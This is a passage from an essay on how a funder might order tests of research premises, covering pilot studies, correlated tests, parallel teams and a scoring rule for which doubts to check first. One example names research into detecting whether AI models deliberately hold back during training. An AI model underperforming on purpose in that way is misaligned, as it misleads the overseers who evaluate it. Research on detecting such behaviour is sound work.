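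Steinhardt also recommends looking for quick ways to learn whether a part is feasible before doing it in full. Suppose a three-month pilot study of C would detect half of the cases in which C is false. The pilot has a 25% chance of revealing a failure and takes 0.25 years, so its score is 0.25/0.25 = 1. It should therefore come before even the test of B, although the full test of C would otherwise come last. Adding the pilot reduces the average time from 1.44 years to 1.33.

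Correlations make the best order harder to find. If B and C tend to be true together, a pass on B makes C less likely to fail, so testing C becomes less urgent. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that the general problem with dependent tests is NP-complete, so no known fast method always finds the best order. With three premises, a funder can compare all the possible orders, but still has to know how strongly the premises are related.

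Testing one premise at a time also saves money but takes longer. If all three premises pass, one team needs four years, whatever the order. Three teams working at once would need at most two years, and would stop after 1.12 years on average. They would use about 3.1 team-years on average, compared with 1.44 for one team using the best order. A funder who expects dangerous systems soon might think the time saved is worth the extra money.

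The best premise to test first may not be the best one to improve. Barrett and colleagues combine the two questions in one score for choosing which doubts to investigate. They add the probability that a doubt is correct to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divide the sum by the effort required. A doubt that is probably correct is a good one to check early, but the developer is less likely to refute it. In their example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65 while the gains are 0.08 and 0.03, so the gains barely affect the order. They suggest checking how much the result depends on the weights.

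Stopping at the first failure also assumes that the failure is conclusive. Steinhardt points out that one failed attempt usually rules out only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. A team might spend a year trying and failing to find a way to tell whether models hold back during training, even though another approach would have worked. If the funder treated that failure as proof that B was false, it would abandon A and C too soon.
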